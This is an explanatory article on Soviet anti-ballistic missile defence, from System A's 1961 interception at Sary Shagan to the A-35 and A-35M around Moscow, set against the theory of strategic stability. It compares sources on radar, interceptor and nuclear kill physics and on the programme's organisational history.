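# Soviet ballistic missile defence (the A-35 system and its successors) and strategic stability

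## What are missile defence and strategic stability?

Missile defence is the attempt to destroy the warheads of ballistic missiles in flight. It uses radars to find the warheads, computers to work out their paths and interceptor rockets to meet them. A warhead is the nuclear weapon in its heat-resistant casing, which separates from the missile and falls on the target. ABM stands for anti-ballistic missile, meaning a single interceptor, though writers often use it for the whole system. The Soviet Union began work on missile defence in the 1950s and brought down a ballistic missile warhead in a test in 1961. In the 1970s it put a working defence around Moscow, and a descendant of that system is still there today.

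Strategic stability is a less precise idea than missile defence. It concerns whether two nuclear-armed states have reason to attack each other in a crisis or to keep adding weapons in peacetime. American strategists developed the idea while Soviet engineers were building their first interceptors. Missile defence affects strategic stability because a state that can stop missiles can also protect itself from retaliation.

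### The flight of an intercontinental missile

An intercontinental missile is under power for only a few minutes, and its warhead coasts the rest of the way. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides the flight into three phases. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the engines burn and the missile climbs out of the atmosphere. In an example from Wright's *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026), a missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres burns its engines for three minutes, ends boost about 200 kilometres up, and has a total flight time of about 35 minutes. By the end of boost the missile is moving at roughly 7 kilometres a second, and its speed and direction then largely determine where a single warhead will land.

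The midcourse phase lasts the next 20 to 30 minutes. The warhead coasts through space under gravity alone, and on the path that needs the least energy for that range, it peaks at about 1,300 kilometres. Some missiles carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target, which is known as MIRV. A small upper stage usually releases them one at a time early in this phase, changing course slightly between releases.

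The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at a height of about 100 kilometres. A warhead travelling at 7 kilometres a second, at about 22 degrees below the horizontal, covers the remaining 260 kilometres or so to the ground in under 40 seconds. *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) gives a round figure of 30 seconds.

The boost phase looks the most attractive to a defender, because the missile is one large target with a bright plume and everything it carries is still on board. But the American Physical Society panel estimates that an interceptor fired from land, sea or air would usually have to start within about 500 kilometres of the point of interception, less than a minute after sensors detected the launch. American missile silos were thousands of kilometres from Soviet territory, so no defence around Moscow could attempt a boost-phase interception.

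That left the other two phases, and engineers built a different interceptor for each. Long-range interceptors attack warheads above the atmosphere, and short-range ones attack them inside it, in the last seconds of flight.

Warheads are hard to intercept above the atmosphere because there is no air to separate them from lighter objects. A balloon and a heavy warhead released together follow the same path, so an attacker can surround each warhead with light decoys and chaff, a cloud of metal strips that reflect radar. Together with jammers, these are known as penetration aids. Spent rocket stages and other debris also travel with the warheads. The light objects slow down and fall behind once they reach the atmosphere, but the panel estimates that this removes them only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes. A defender can therefore fire early and guess which objects are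 warheads, or wait for the air to separate them and have almost no time left. Waiting also shrinks the area that one battery can protect to roughly a single city or command post, such as Moscow, which was both.

### What a defence has to do

A missile defence must, in order, detect the attack, track the objects, tell the warheads from the decoys, launch interceptors, guide them, and destroy the target.

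Long-range radars detect missiles, or satellites spot their plumes as they rise. A battle-management radar then tracks each object by measuring its position repeatedly. Because only gravity acts on a warhead in space, a computer can predict its path with some accuracy. Telling warheads from decoys is the hardest step, according to a 2012 US National Academies review quoted by the American Physical Society panel. Nothing in the panel's own account suggests that anyone has solved the problem since.

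The defence has little time for the later tasks. If a radar first detects a warhead 2,000 kilometres away, and the warhead is travelling at 7 kilometres a second, it will arrive in less than five minutes. In that time the defence must choose its targets, fire, and steer the interceptor to where the warhead will be.

An interceptor can destroy its target by colliding with it, as present-day American long-range interceptors do, or by exploding near it. Guidance in the 1960s was too imprecise to rely on for a collision, so the interceptors that both superpowers went on to deploy against long-range missiles carried nuclear warheads, which could destroy a target despite a near miss. But a nuclear explosion also ionises the air around it, and radars cannot see through the ionised air, a problem known as radar blackout. An attacker could set off a warhead early to blind the defender's radars, and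 the defender's own interceptors could have the same effect.

The chain fails if any one of the six steps fails. If each step works 95 times in 100, and the steps fail independently, the chain works about 74 times in 100. Firing a second interceptor at the same target makes up for a faulty rocket, but it doesn't help if the computer has mistaken the warhead for a decoy.

A defence that stops three in four conventional bombs is a great success, but the same rate against nuclear weapons may mean the loss of several cities. From this the panel, which studied the defence of the United States against North Korea, concludes that a defence gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but begins to affect the other side's plans at once. This conclusion is equally relevant to the Soviet case.

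### First strikes, retaliation and two kinds of stability

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. In a second strike, or retaliation, the attacked side strikes back with whatever forces survive.

The distinction came out of a practical worry about whether American bombers would survive a Soviet attack. Michael Gerson's history of the idea in *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013) describes a study of American bomber bases that Albert Wohlstetter led in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US Air Force. The United States planned to send its B-47 bombers to bases abroad when war looked likely, and Wohlstetter estimated that a Soviet attack with 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each would have destroyed 75 to 85 per cent of those it had sent. The United States had far more atomic weapons than the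 Soviet Union at the time, but Wohlstetter argued that the total mattered less than the number that would survive an attack.

Assured destruction is the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a first strike. Damage limitation means reducing the harm of a nuclear war to one's own country, whether by attacking the enemy's weapons, intercepting them or sheltering the population. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, which Wohlstetter wrote with Henry Rowen in 1959, called for forces that could both deter a war and limit the damage if one came. But the two aims conflict, because an interceptor that limits damage to one country also reduces the other's ability to retaliate, on which its assured destruction depends.

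The word "stability" covers two conditions, and the Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a study for the US Congress, treated them as separate tests that any defence ought to pass:

- **First-strike stability** is a condition in which neither side gains enough by striking first to be tempted in a crisis. Many sources, this one included, call it crisis stability. Glenn Kent and David Thaler, whose definition Colby and Gerson reprint, add that fear counts as well as greed: a leader might strike because waiting looked worse.
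- **Arms-race stability** is a condition in which neither side is driven to add weapons to offset the other's. Defences strain it because of how long weapons take to build. The American Physical Society panel points out that a major system needs a decade or more to develop and must then stay useful for another decade, so planners have to guess what the enemy will have in 20 years, and they tend to guess high.

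A change can improve crisis stability while harming arms race stability, or the reverse. Suppose each side has 200 missiles in silos, and a missile fired at a silo has an even chance of destroying the missile inside. If one side fires all its missiles at the other's silos, 100 of the victim's missiles survive on average. If an arms race first doubles both forces, 200 survive on average, which makes a first strike less attractive.

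### Schelling's reciprocal fear

The best-known explanation of why leaders who did not want a war might start one came from Thomas Schelling, an economist who had recently turned to nuclear strategy. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small fear of attack on each side could multiply as each began to fear the other's fear. His example was a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same thing.

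Schelling then gave a numerical example in which peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim of one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Both sides therefore prefer peace, but each has some chance, known to both, of attacking by mistake or out of irrationality despite deciding not to. If that chance is 20 per cent on each side, a decision to hold back is worth 0.64 and a decision to attack 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 80 per cent, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Both sides will hold back as long as the chance is below 1 − *h* for each, where *h* is the value of a successful surprise attack, which makes the limit 50 per cent in this example.

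Schelling had set out to find a spiral of fear, but this model did not produce one. Fear either made war certain or had no effect on what the two sides decided. The spiral appeared when he gave each side an imperfect warning system. A government that grows more worried will require less evidence before it launches, which makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm. That gives the other government good reason to worry and to require less evidence too. The process may stabilise or keep escalating, depending on how strongly each side reacts.

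The simpler model is still useful because it shows where a missile defence might enter the calculation. Anything that makes a surprise attack more advantageous raises *h*. If *h* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the highest chance of error at which peace can last falls from 50 to 20 per cent, even though neither side has become more hostile.

Historians disagree about how much of this was Schelling's invention. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, credits him with introducing stability to nuclear strategy and traces the idea to the national income models he had built as a young economist to study whether a system would settle again after a shock. Gerson holds that nobody can take credit for an idea that many people approached during the 1950s, and quotes Wohlstetter and the strategist Bernard Brodie warning as early as 1954 that vulnerable forces would make their owners trigger-happy. The worry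 was clearly older than Schelling's paper, but the formal model of how it might grow or die away seems to have been his.

Gerson finds no generally accepted definition of strategic stability and no agreed way to measure it. In 1955 a panel advising President Eisenhower foresaw a period when each superpower could destroy the other no matter who struck first, and called it one of "instability". Later strategists considered the same condition the model of stability.

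American strategists assumed that Soviet leaders would see a vulnerable force, or a surprise attack, much as they did themselves. Gerson notes that the strategists had little if any evidence for this, and that the relevant Soviet archives were still closed when he wrote.

### The puzzle, and the systems

Each superpower relied for its safety on the other's belief that a first strike would bring ruinous retaliation. Missile defences could weaken that belief, because a system too weak to stop a full attack might still stop many of the missiles that survived a first strike. A government that can protect its people from nuclear attack has an obvious reason to do so, but its defences could endanger another country even if nobody intended to attack. What the Soviet Union built determines whether Moscow's defences were ever good enough to have that effect, or whether it was enough that American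 planners feared they might be.

There were five missile defence systems. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences midway through the sequence, in a treaty that was in force from 1972 to 2002.

| System | Dates | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| System A | Work began in 1956; first interception in March 1961 | Experimental system at the Sary Shagan test range in Kazakhstan |
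| A-35 | Development from the late 1950s; first part in operation in the early 1970s | First defence of Moscow |
| A-35M | In service from 1978 | Upgraded A-35 |
| A-135 | Formally in service from 1995 | Replacement for the A-35M, designed with both long-range and short-range interceptors |
| A-235 | In development, with flight tests since the 2010s | Planned successor to the A-135 |

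## How did the Soviet Union first intercept a long-range missile, in 1961?

The Soviet missile defence programme grew out of a 1953 letter in which seven marshals, Georgy Zhukov among them, asked the Communist Party's Central Committee for a defence against ballistic missiles. In September a government scientific council met to discuss the request. Its secretary, Nikolai Ostapenko, took the minutes. He later became a deputy to Grigory Kisunko, the designer of the first Soviet missile defences, and helped direct the tests. Boris Malashevich interviewed him about the meeting and the tests in *Исповедь Главного конструктора* ("The Chief Designer's Confession"). Ostapenko admired Kisunko and resented his rivals, so his judgements of people need some caution, but he saw most of these events himself.

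### The dispute of 1953

Soviet engineers had studied missile defence before and given up. Military Review's *Unique and forgotten* describes two failed schemes. One was a radar called Pluto, with four 15-metre dishes on a 30-metre tower, which its designers abandoned in 1946 because Soviet industry could not build anything like it. The other was a 1949 plan to protect a single area against the German V-2 rocket, which its designers judged unworkable.

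Several of the country's leading specialists thought the marshals were asking for the impossible. Alexander Mints, a radio engineer, said it made as much sense as firing one shell at another. Alexander Raspletin, who designed anti-aircraft missile systems, called the idea a stupid fantasy. According to a General Illarionov, Raspletin also said he had consulted Mstislav Keldysh, a mathematician, and Sergei Korolev, the designer of the Soviet Union's long-range missiles. Keldysh reportedly doubted that a defence could ever be reliable enough, and Korolev was sure that missile designers would always find ways round it. These last two opinions are third-hand and rest on Illarionov's memory. Korolev's objection differs from the others because better radars and interceptors would not overcome it.

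Kisunko, then in his mid-thirties, replied with calculations. He was a physicist from eastern Ukraine. The Soviet state had shot his father in 1938 as an enemy of the people, and Kisunko had forged a certificate of social origin to get into higher education. After war service in air defence, he taught at a military academy in Leningrad. One of his students there, Sergei Beria, the son of Stalin's security chief, brought him to KB-1, the Moscow design bureau for guided missiles, where Raspletin also worked.

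The calculations mattered because a warhead is a poor radar target. Ostapenko puts its reflection at about a hundredth of an aircraft's. Because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, a radar that could detect a bomber 300 kilometres away would detect a warhead at only about 95 kilometres. A warhead travelling at 4 kilometres a second covers that distance in 24 seconds. Kisunko argued that an antenna about 20 metres across would solve the problem, and that Soviet industry could now build one.

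He did not persuade the council. It handed the question to a commission that included Mints and Raspletin, and only one firm supporter of missile defence, Fyodor Lukin, the chief engineer of KB-1. Lukin advised starting soon and promising nothing, since even a failure would produce work useful for anti-aircraft weapons. Raspletin would not take on the job himself, but he conceded that perhaps one of the scientists in his bureau could study it. Kisunko also had the backing of Dmitry Ustinov, the minister in charge of the defence industry. The project seems to have gone ahead because a study was cheap and had a powerful patron, even though the scientific argument was still unsettled.

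By 1955 Kisunko had his own team within KB-1, and on 17 August 1956 the government ordered the construction of System A and a test range for it at Sary Shagan, near Lake Balkhash. System A was meant to establish how many radars a working defence would need, what kind of interceptor it would use, and how to control them all. On 7 June 1957 the team used an experimental radar to obtain its first echoes from a warhead and from the body of the missile that had carried it.

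### How System A worked

System A covered a very large area. The CIA's *Antimissile Complex Sary Shagan, USSR* (1961) estimated from photographs that the whole complex covered about 8,400 square miles (nearly 22,000 square kilometres), with housing for 11,000 workers. It also noted that three of the instrument sites formed a triangle.

The target missiles came from Kapustin Yar, a test site on the lower Volga some 2,000 kilometres to the west. A missile that travels that distance on the path needing the least energy arrives at about 4 kilometres a second, compared with 7 for an intercontinental missile.

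The Dunay-2 search radar, on the lake shore, was the first part of System A to detect the target. O'Connor (2009), in *Russian/Soviet Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, gives its range as 1,200 kilometres, which left at most about five minutes before impact. Dunay-2 could locate the warhead roughly, but not accurately enough to guide an interceptor. Three precision radars, at the corners of a triangle with sides of about 150 kilometres, provided the accuracy needed. They sent their measurements by radio link to the M-40 computer, which calculated the warhead's path and when to fire.

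The interceptor was the V-1000, a two-stage missile launched from a fixed rail. Another radar steered it onto its course, and the computer then sent it commands, including the one to detonate. O'Connor gives it a range of 300 kilometres but a ceiling of only 25 kilometres, so it intercepted its targets well inside the atmosphere, about ten seconds before the warhead would have reached the ground.

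The V-1000 carried 16,000 tungsten carbide balls packed in TNT. The explosion threw them outwards into a flat disc, and the warhead flew through it. The balls needed little speed of their own because the warhead hit them so fast. At 4 kilometres a second, each gram of metal strikes with about 8,000 joules, nearly twice the energy that a gram of TNT releases.

According to Ostapenko, the charge worked only if the guidance was accurate to between 50 and 75 metres. A rough calculation shows why. If 16,000 balls spread evenly over a disc with a radius of 50 metres, there are about two per square metre, and a warhead presenting one square metre to them has an 87 per cent chance of being hit at least once. At 75 metres there is less than one ball per square metre, and the chance falls to about 60 per cent. The timing had to be just as precise, because the warhead moved 40 metres in a hundredth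 of a second.

### Finding a warhead from three distances

A single radar can locate an object by measuring its direction and distance, but it measures direction much less accurately. At 100 kilometres, an error of a tenth of a degree misplaces the target by 175 metres, more than the V-1000's charge could tolerate. The radar calculates distance from the time the echo takes to return. A timing error of one microsecond changes the measured distance by 150 metres, and electronic circuits could already measure time much more finely than that. Ostapenko says that relying on one radar for the accuracy they needed would have been an unacceptable risk.

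Kisunko's solution was to ignore the directions and use only the distances from three radars. If one radar finds that the warhead is 90 kilometres away, the warhead must lie somewhere on a sphere with a radius of 90 kilometres around that radar. A second radar gives a second sphere, and the two spheres meet in a circle. The third sphere cuts that circle at two points, one above the ground and the other the same distance below it. The warhead is at the upper one. (Ostapenko calls this triangulation, though strictly that word means working from angles.)

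The arithmetic is simple enough for a slow computer. Put the first radar at the origin, the second at a distance *d* along the *x* axis and the third at the remaining corner of the triangle, and call the three measured distances *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃. Then, treating the ground as flat:

- *x* = (*r*₁² − *r*₂² + *d*²) / 2*d*
- *y* = (*r*₁² − *r*₃² + *d*² − *dx*) / √3*d*
- height = √(*r*₁² − *x*² − *y*²)

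Suppose *d* is 150 kilometres and all three radars measure a range of 90.14 kilometres. The formulas give *x* = 75, *y* = 43.3 and a height of 25 kilometres, so the warhead is directly over the centre of the triangle, at the V-1000's ceiling.

The method is less accurate at low heights. In this example, if all three distances are 10 metres too long, *x* and *y* don't change but the calculated height is 36 metres too great. But the three radars located the interceptor in the same way as the warhead, and interception depended on the distance between them. An error that affects both measurements equally largely cancels out as the two objects approach each other.

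All this had to happen continuously while the warhead fell. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *M-40 Computer* gives the machine's speed as up to 40,000 operations a second and its main memory as 4,096 words of 36 bits, or about 18 kilobytes. In a tenth of a second, it could perform up to 4,000 operations while the warhead moved 400 metres. Sergei Lebedev and Vsevolod Burtsev, who led its design, built it to receive new radar data without stopping its calculations. Kisunko had based his plans on such a computer in 1953, when the Soviet Union had only a handful of computers and none that could do the job.

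### From November 1960 to March 1961

The V-1000 first flew on 11 October 1957, but three years passed before one came close to a target. On 24 November 1960 the team fired at the warhead of an R-5, an older missile with a shorter range than the R-12 they used the following spring. The interceptor passed close enough to destroy the warhead, but the warhead survived.

Accounts differ on why the V-1000 did not destroy the target. O'Connor writes that the missile had no live charge on board, which would make this a rehearsal. Ostapenko says that it carried both measuring instruments and a fragmentation charge, and that the charge failed to destroy the target even though the instruments showed it was within lethal radius. He says the team then switched to a charge by a different designer. Ostapenko's version is more likely, since he was a director of the tests and the change of charge would be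 odd if nobody had tried the first.

Another 11 launches failed because various components broke down. The next attempt, on 4 March 1961, began with a ban on radio transmissions, and then the computer failed. The team got it working again, the V-1000 took off, and the display indicated that the charge had exploded and destroyed the R-12's warhead. Film from tracking cameras confirmed this, and searchers found pieces of the warhead on the range.

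After that the system worked. O'Connor records that it destroyed an R-5 warhead 22 days later and made 11 successful interceptions in total. Ostapenko counts 11 more firings at warheads after 4 March and 18 for other purposes, all without failure. This suggests that faulty parts, rather than the method, had caused the earlier breakdowns.

A run of 11 successes partly answers Keldysh's doubts about reliability. A system that succeeded only 76% of the time would still pass all 11 tests in about one series out of 20. Engineers had also prepared the equipment in advance for these tests, whereas a defence in service would have to work whenever an attack came.

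### What the interception proved

The interceptor exploded near the warhead and destroyed it with fragments, as both Ostapenko and the computer museum report. Soviet and Russian accounts have often exaggerated this result. RIA Novosti's *40 Years Ago Russians Proved That Ballistic Missiles Are Vulnerable* (2001), for example, quoted the Russian missile forces' press service, which called it a "direct hit". A direct hit would have required an accuracy of about a metre, some 50 times better than System A was designed to achieve.

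The Soviet test was the first non-nuclear interception of an intermediate-range missile, according to Gruntman's *Intercept 1961*. This was a considerable advance, because a missile with a longer range arrives faster and leaves the defence less time. American anti-aircraft missiles had already intercepted short-range ballistic missiles. The US Army's Hawk had destroyed one by the middle of 1960, and a Nike Hercules hit a Corporal on 3 June 1960, according to *Nike Hercules*, a history of the interceptor. Nikolayev (2001), in *40 Years Back a Soviet Antimissile Made First-Ever Ballistic Interception*, was therefore mistaken in reporting the Soviet test as the first interception of any ballistic missile.

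Ostapenko says that the United States took another 23 years, until June 1984, to match it. But the American test was harder, because the interceptor had to collide in space with a target that imitated an intercontinental warhead. A fairer comparison is with the Nike-Zeus, the nuclear interceptor that the US Army was developing at the time. The Soviet team was far more accurate, though against a slower target. *A Majestic Bullseye* (Lang, 2018) describes the first Zeus attempt against an intercontinental missile, in July 1962. The Zeus passed within 2 kilometres of a target travelling at 16,000 miles an hour (about 7 kilometres a second), which was close enough for a nuclear explosion to destroy it.

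The interception showed that Mints and Raspletin had been wrong to think the task impossible, but it did not answer Korolev's objection. Unlike defenders in a real attack, the team at Sary Shagan knew which missile was coming, where it would come from and roughly when, and it faced one warhead without decoys or jamming.

Later in 1961, Soviet engineers used System A to test three devices meant to help Soviet missiles get through a missile defence, including a decoy called Kaktus and a jammer called Krot. In 1961 and 1962 they also exploded nuclear weapons at high altitude to see how the explosions affected radars and communications. O'Connor writes that the explosions did not affect System A, but he gives no measurements.

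Soviet leaders were less cautious in public. In 1960 Nikita Khrushchev and his defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, had said that no means of fighting ballistic missiles existed. In a CIA list of Soviet statements on the subject, the first claim of success is from 1961. Khrushchev was soon boasting of a weapon that could hit a fly in space. Gavrilin (2008), a veteran of the programme, recalls the remark in *Эпоха «классической» ракетно-космической обороны* ("The Era of 'Classical' Missile and Space Defence").

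In April 1958, almost three years before System A destroyed its first warhead, the government had commissioned the A-35 to defend Moscow. The A-35's designers later gave up System A's fragmentation warheads and three-radar method in favour of nuclear interceptors.

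## How was the A-35 system around Moscow designed to work?

The first design for the A-35 was a much larger version of System A. HFUnderground's *A-35 Aldan*, a page on a hobbyists' wiki, dates the decree that began the project to 8 April 1958. O'Connor dates the order for full development to 1960 and says the original plan was to place V-1000 interceptors at 32 launch sites around Moscow.

The fullest inside account comes from General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile and space defence forces from 1967 to 1986. His recollections and those of his officers make up much of *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility", 2019), published for the centenary of his birth. He writes that Kisunko's bureau finished a draft design in June 1961, three months after the interception at Sary Shagan. The design called for a command post, eight radars covering every direction, and 32 firing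 complexes, each with its own launchers and radars. The system was meant to intercept the Titan II and the Minuteman II, American missiles that each carried one warhead.

A commission under General Pavel Batitsky reviewed the design in the autumn of 1962. After a stormy final session, Batitsky asked Kisunko whether everything would work as he said. Kisunko swore that it would. Batitsky then kissed him and told everyone else to be quiet.

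### From 32 firing complexes to eight

Within two years, a new draft design, completed in 1964, replaced the fragmentation charge with a nuclear one and cut the number of firing complexes to 16. Votintsev attributes both changes to Operation K, the high-altitude nuclear tests, which showed that a nuclear charge could destroy a warhead from much further away. (He dates the operation to December 1956, probably by mistake, since the high-altitude explosions took place in 1961 and 1962.) He doesn't explain why a greater lethal distance meant fewer complexes. Each shot was probably more likely to succeed, so the defence needed fewer shots for each target.

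The designers first planned a low-yield nuclear warhead but then chose one of a megaton, which O'Connor says let the system work with less accurate guidance. Georgy Troshin, a missile defence veteran and Kisunko's biographer, writes in the Votintsev volume that the designers eventually replaced System A's three widely spaced radars with a single station and made up for the lost accuracy with a bigger explosion. At a range of 350 kilometres, an error of a tenth of a degree misplaces a target by about 610 metres. A megaton explosion could still be effective with a miss that large, whereas the V-1000's tungsten balls would have been useless.

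Soviet sources count 16 complexes in the 1964 plan and Western sources count eight because they were counting different things. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002) describes eight complexes with 16 interceptors each, 128 in all. According to O'Connor, each complex had two launch areas, each with eight launchers and a set of radars. If a Soviet "firing complex" was one launch area, both counts describe the same 128 launchers. For the finished system, Troshin gives only four launchers per complex, but this would make 32 in total, half the number that the other two sources report.

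Construction slowed in 1968, and by 1969–70 the builders had completed only four of the eight sites, with 64 interceptors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. When Votintsev toured the site at Klin in 1967, Kisunko told him it was already five months behind schedule, but a general in the defence ministry's procurement branch said the whole programme was two to four years behind.

Meanwhile the United States was developing missiles with several warheads. Votintsev recalls that the state trials, which used one large radar and three firing complexes, confirmed that the A-35 could destroy a missile with a single warhead but not one with several. The government therefore decided to finish a second large radar and five more firing complexes, and to stop all other work. He dates this decision to around 1971, before the ABM Treaty set legal limits. The Soviet authorities therefore already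 had a technical reason not to build additional sites, although the Union of Concerned Scientists attributes the reduction in planned sites to the treaty.

O'Connor's coordinates put all four finished sites between 80 and 85 kilometres from the centre of Moscow. Two lie to the north-west, one to the south-west and one to the north-east. Three of the four unfinished sites lie to the south and east, so the builders seem to have prioritised the directions from which they expected American missiles.

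### From first warning to launch

Missiles fired at Moscow from the American Midwest would have come over the Arctic, where the radars that Western intelligence called Hen House would have been the first to detect them. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, writes that the first two, at Olenegorsk on the Kola Peninsula and Skrunda in Latvia, entered service in August 1970, and that their main task was probably to warn the Moscow system. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union had Hen House radars at six sites around its edges, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003).

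A Hen House antenna was about 200 metres long and 20 metres high, and used wavelengths of 1.5 to 2 metres. The antenna was fixed, but changing the radio frequency swung its beam from side to side across a 30-degree sector. The beam could not move up or down. An antenna of that length produces a beam about half a degree wide, which at 2,500 kilometres is more than 20 kilometres across. A Hen House could therefore give warning of an attack and its rough direction but could not guide an interceptor. Olenegorsk is about 1,400 kilometres from Moscow, so a warhead detected 2,500 kilometres beyond it would reach Moscow about nine minutes later.

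In 1967 specialists told Votintsev that the northern lights interfered with the Arctic radars and that they could not rule out false alarms from the station on the Kola Peninsula.

Two larger installations near Moscow, the Dunay-3 at Kubinka and the Dunay-3U at Chekhov, then took over the tracking. Western analysts called them Dog House and Cat House. (O'Connor calls the Kubinka radar Dunay-3U and the Chekhov one Dunay-3M.) Podvig gives their wavelength as about 10 centimetres, which gives a much narrower beam from an antenna of the same size. They transmitted continuously instead of in pulses, so the designers put each receiver more than 2 kilometres from its transmitter to keep the outgoing signal from drowning out the echoes.

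Each installation had two radars placed back to back. Each radar at Kubinka covered about 45 degrees and each radar at Chekhov covered 51, for a total of 192 degrees. The eight radars in the original plan would have covered the whole horizon, but the four that the Soviet Union built covered little more than half of it.

A computer at the main command centre worked out the target's path and assigned it to a firing complex. The complex had three radars of its own, known together in the West as Try Add. The largest followed the target. After launch, the other two tracked the interceptors and sent them steering commands and finally the command to detonate. Troshin says the computer ran the whole engagement automatically.

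The interceptor was the A-350, which NATO called Galosh. It had a solid-fuel first stage and a liquid-fuel second stage that steered by swivelling its nozzles. O'Connor gives it a range of 350 kilometres. Some reference works give it a top speed of Mach 4 and a ceiling of 120 kilometres, which are hard to reconcile with that range. Mach 4 is about 1.4 kilometres a second, and a missile that stops accelerating at that speed can coast at most 190 kilometres, even without air resistance. Coasting for 350 kilometres takes at least 1.85 kilometres a second, and a missile that fast could climb to about 175 kilometres if it flew straight up. Troshin says that the A-350 had 20 times the V-1000's height and range. That would mean a height of 500 kilometres and a range of 6,000 kilometres, and the range can't be right. The true ceiling was probably well above 120 kilometres, but these figures aren't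 enough to determine it.

As a rough estimate, if the A-350 averaged 2 kilometres a second and met its target 300 kilometres from the launcher, it would fly for 150 seconds. In that time, a warhead moving at 7 kilometres a second would cover 1,050 kilometres. The complex would therefore have to fire when the warhead was about 1,350 kilometres away, a little over three minutes before impact.

### How a nuclear explosion destroys a warhead in space

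Near the ground, the air absorbs most of the X-rays from a nuclear explosion within a few metres, and the heated air forms the fireball and drives the blast wave. Above the atmosphere, there is almost no air to absorb the X-rays or form a blast wave, so roughly three quarters of a large weapon's energy travels outward in straight lines as X-rays.

A megaton is about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules. If three quarters of that spreads evenly over a sphere, the energy reaching each square centimetre at a distance *R* is

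energy per cm² = 0.75 × 4.2 × 10¹⁵ J / 4π*R*², with *R* in centimetres.

At 1 kilometre from the explosion, each square centimetre of the warhead's exposed side receives about 25,000 joules, the energy in 6 grams of TNT. This falls to about 1,000 joules at 5 kilometres and 250 at 10 kilometres.

The X-rays deliver this energy in less than a millionth of a second, most of it to a thin layer on the surface. The heat has no time to spread inwards, so the layer turns to gas and flies off. The recoil sends a shock wave through the casing that can crack the heat shield, tear it from the structure beneath or break components inside. A warhead with a damaged heat shield may stay on course in space but burn up when it re-enters the atmosphere.

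Neutrons pass through the warhead's casing and split atoms in its uranium or plutonium, which can heat the metal enough to deform it and stop the weapon from working properly. They can also damage the electronics.

Both effects weaken with the square of the distance, so a weapon with 100 times the yield has the same effect at ten times the distance. System A's interceptor had to explode within 50 to 75 metres of its target. An A-350 could destroy an ordinary warhead from a kilometre away, and perhaps from several kilometres, depending on how well the attacker had shielded it. O'Connor gives the A-350's yield as one megaton, but the Union of Concerned Scientists gives it as several megatons. At three megatons, the lethal distance would be about 70 per cent greater than at one.

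Detonating the same weapon at low altitude would have been disastrous because its blast and heat could have reached the people it was supposed to protect. The A-35 therefore had to fire before the atmosphere separated warheads from decoys. Its explosions could also black out its own radars.

### One missile for each firing complex

The number of missiles the A-35 could engage at once depended on how many firing complexes it had, not how many interceptors. General Nikolai Rodionov, who commanded the Moscow missile defence corps from 1978, explains in the Votintsev volume that each complex was originally meant to intercept one "paired target", made up of a warhead and the body of the missile that had carried it. The A-35 attacked both, presumably because its radars could not reliably tell them apart. The need to attack both would also explain why each complex had two radars for guiding interceptors.

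According to *A-135 / ABM-3*, the tracking radars at the launch sites were mechanically steered dishes, so each could follow objects in only one small part of the sky at a time. In the timetable above, an engagement would occupy a complex for two and a half minutes, and any other missile arriving in that time would need another complex. Eight complexes could therefore engage eight missiles at once, and the remaining interceptors were useful only for second shots or later arrivals. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives a similar design goal of six to eight missiles.

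MIRVs undermined this design. Votintsev names the Minuteman III and the submarine-launched Poseidon among the new American missiles, which carried three to ten warheads. A single Poseidon with ten warheads would have presented more targets than the A-35 had firing complexes. An explosion might destroy two warheads travelling close together, but warheads heading for separate targets could be too far apart. To keep up, the Soviet Union would have had to build another set of radars for each extra warhead the United States fitted to a missile it was buying anyway.

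### The A-35M

The government ordered an upgrade, the A-35M, in June 1971, before the original system was complete. According to Rodionov, the main change was that the command centre could now direct all eight complexes together against a single "complex target", meaning a missile accompanied by decoys and other objects. The A-35 had divided its radars among eight simple targets.

Votintsev says the upgraded system could destroy such missiles "with certain limitations". Troshin says it could handle a warhead among light and heavy decoys but still could not stop missiles that combined MIRVs with penetration aids. His criticism is somewhat more credible because he admired the A-35M and ranked its automation with that of the American Moon programme.

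The A-35M upgrade also changed how crews handled the interceptors. They fuelled and armed them only at a technical base, and dummies of the same weight stood on the launchers. The launchers were in the open in a densely populated region, and the A-350 interceptor carried corrosive liquid fuel and a nuclear charge. Votintsev considered it unacceptable to keep armed missiles there permanently, since an accident or sabotage could have spread radioactive material. The upgrade shortened the time needed to bring out the real missiles in a crisis, though Votintsev does not say by how much.

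In a surprise attack by intercontinental missiles, crews would have had about 30 minutes to fuel, arm, transport and load the interceptors. Unless they could work extraordinarily fast, the A-35M could defend Moscow only if Soviet leaders expected an attack and prepared for it. This matters for crisis stability because the United States might have mistaken a sensible precaution, moving the interceptors to their launchers, for preparation for war.

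### Why Kisunko lost his post

Kisunko did not see the upgrade through. His main opponent was Vladimir Markov, who became a deputy minister of the radio industry in 1968. In January 1970 the ministry combined Kisunko's bureau with several other institutes and factories into an organisation called Vympel. Markov headed it and Kisunko became his deputy for science, as V. N. Moiseenko confirms in a memoir of Vympel's software bureau.

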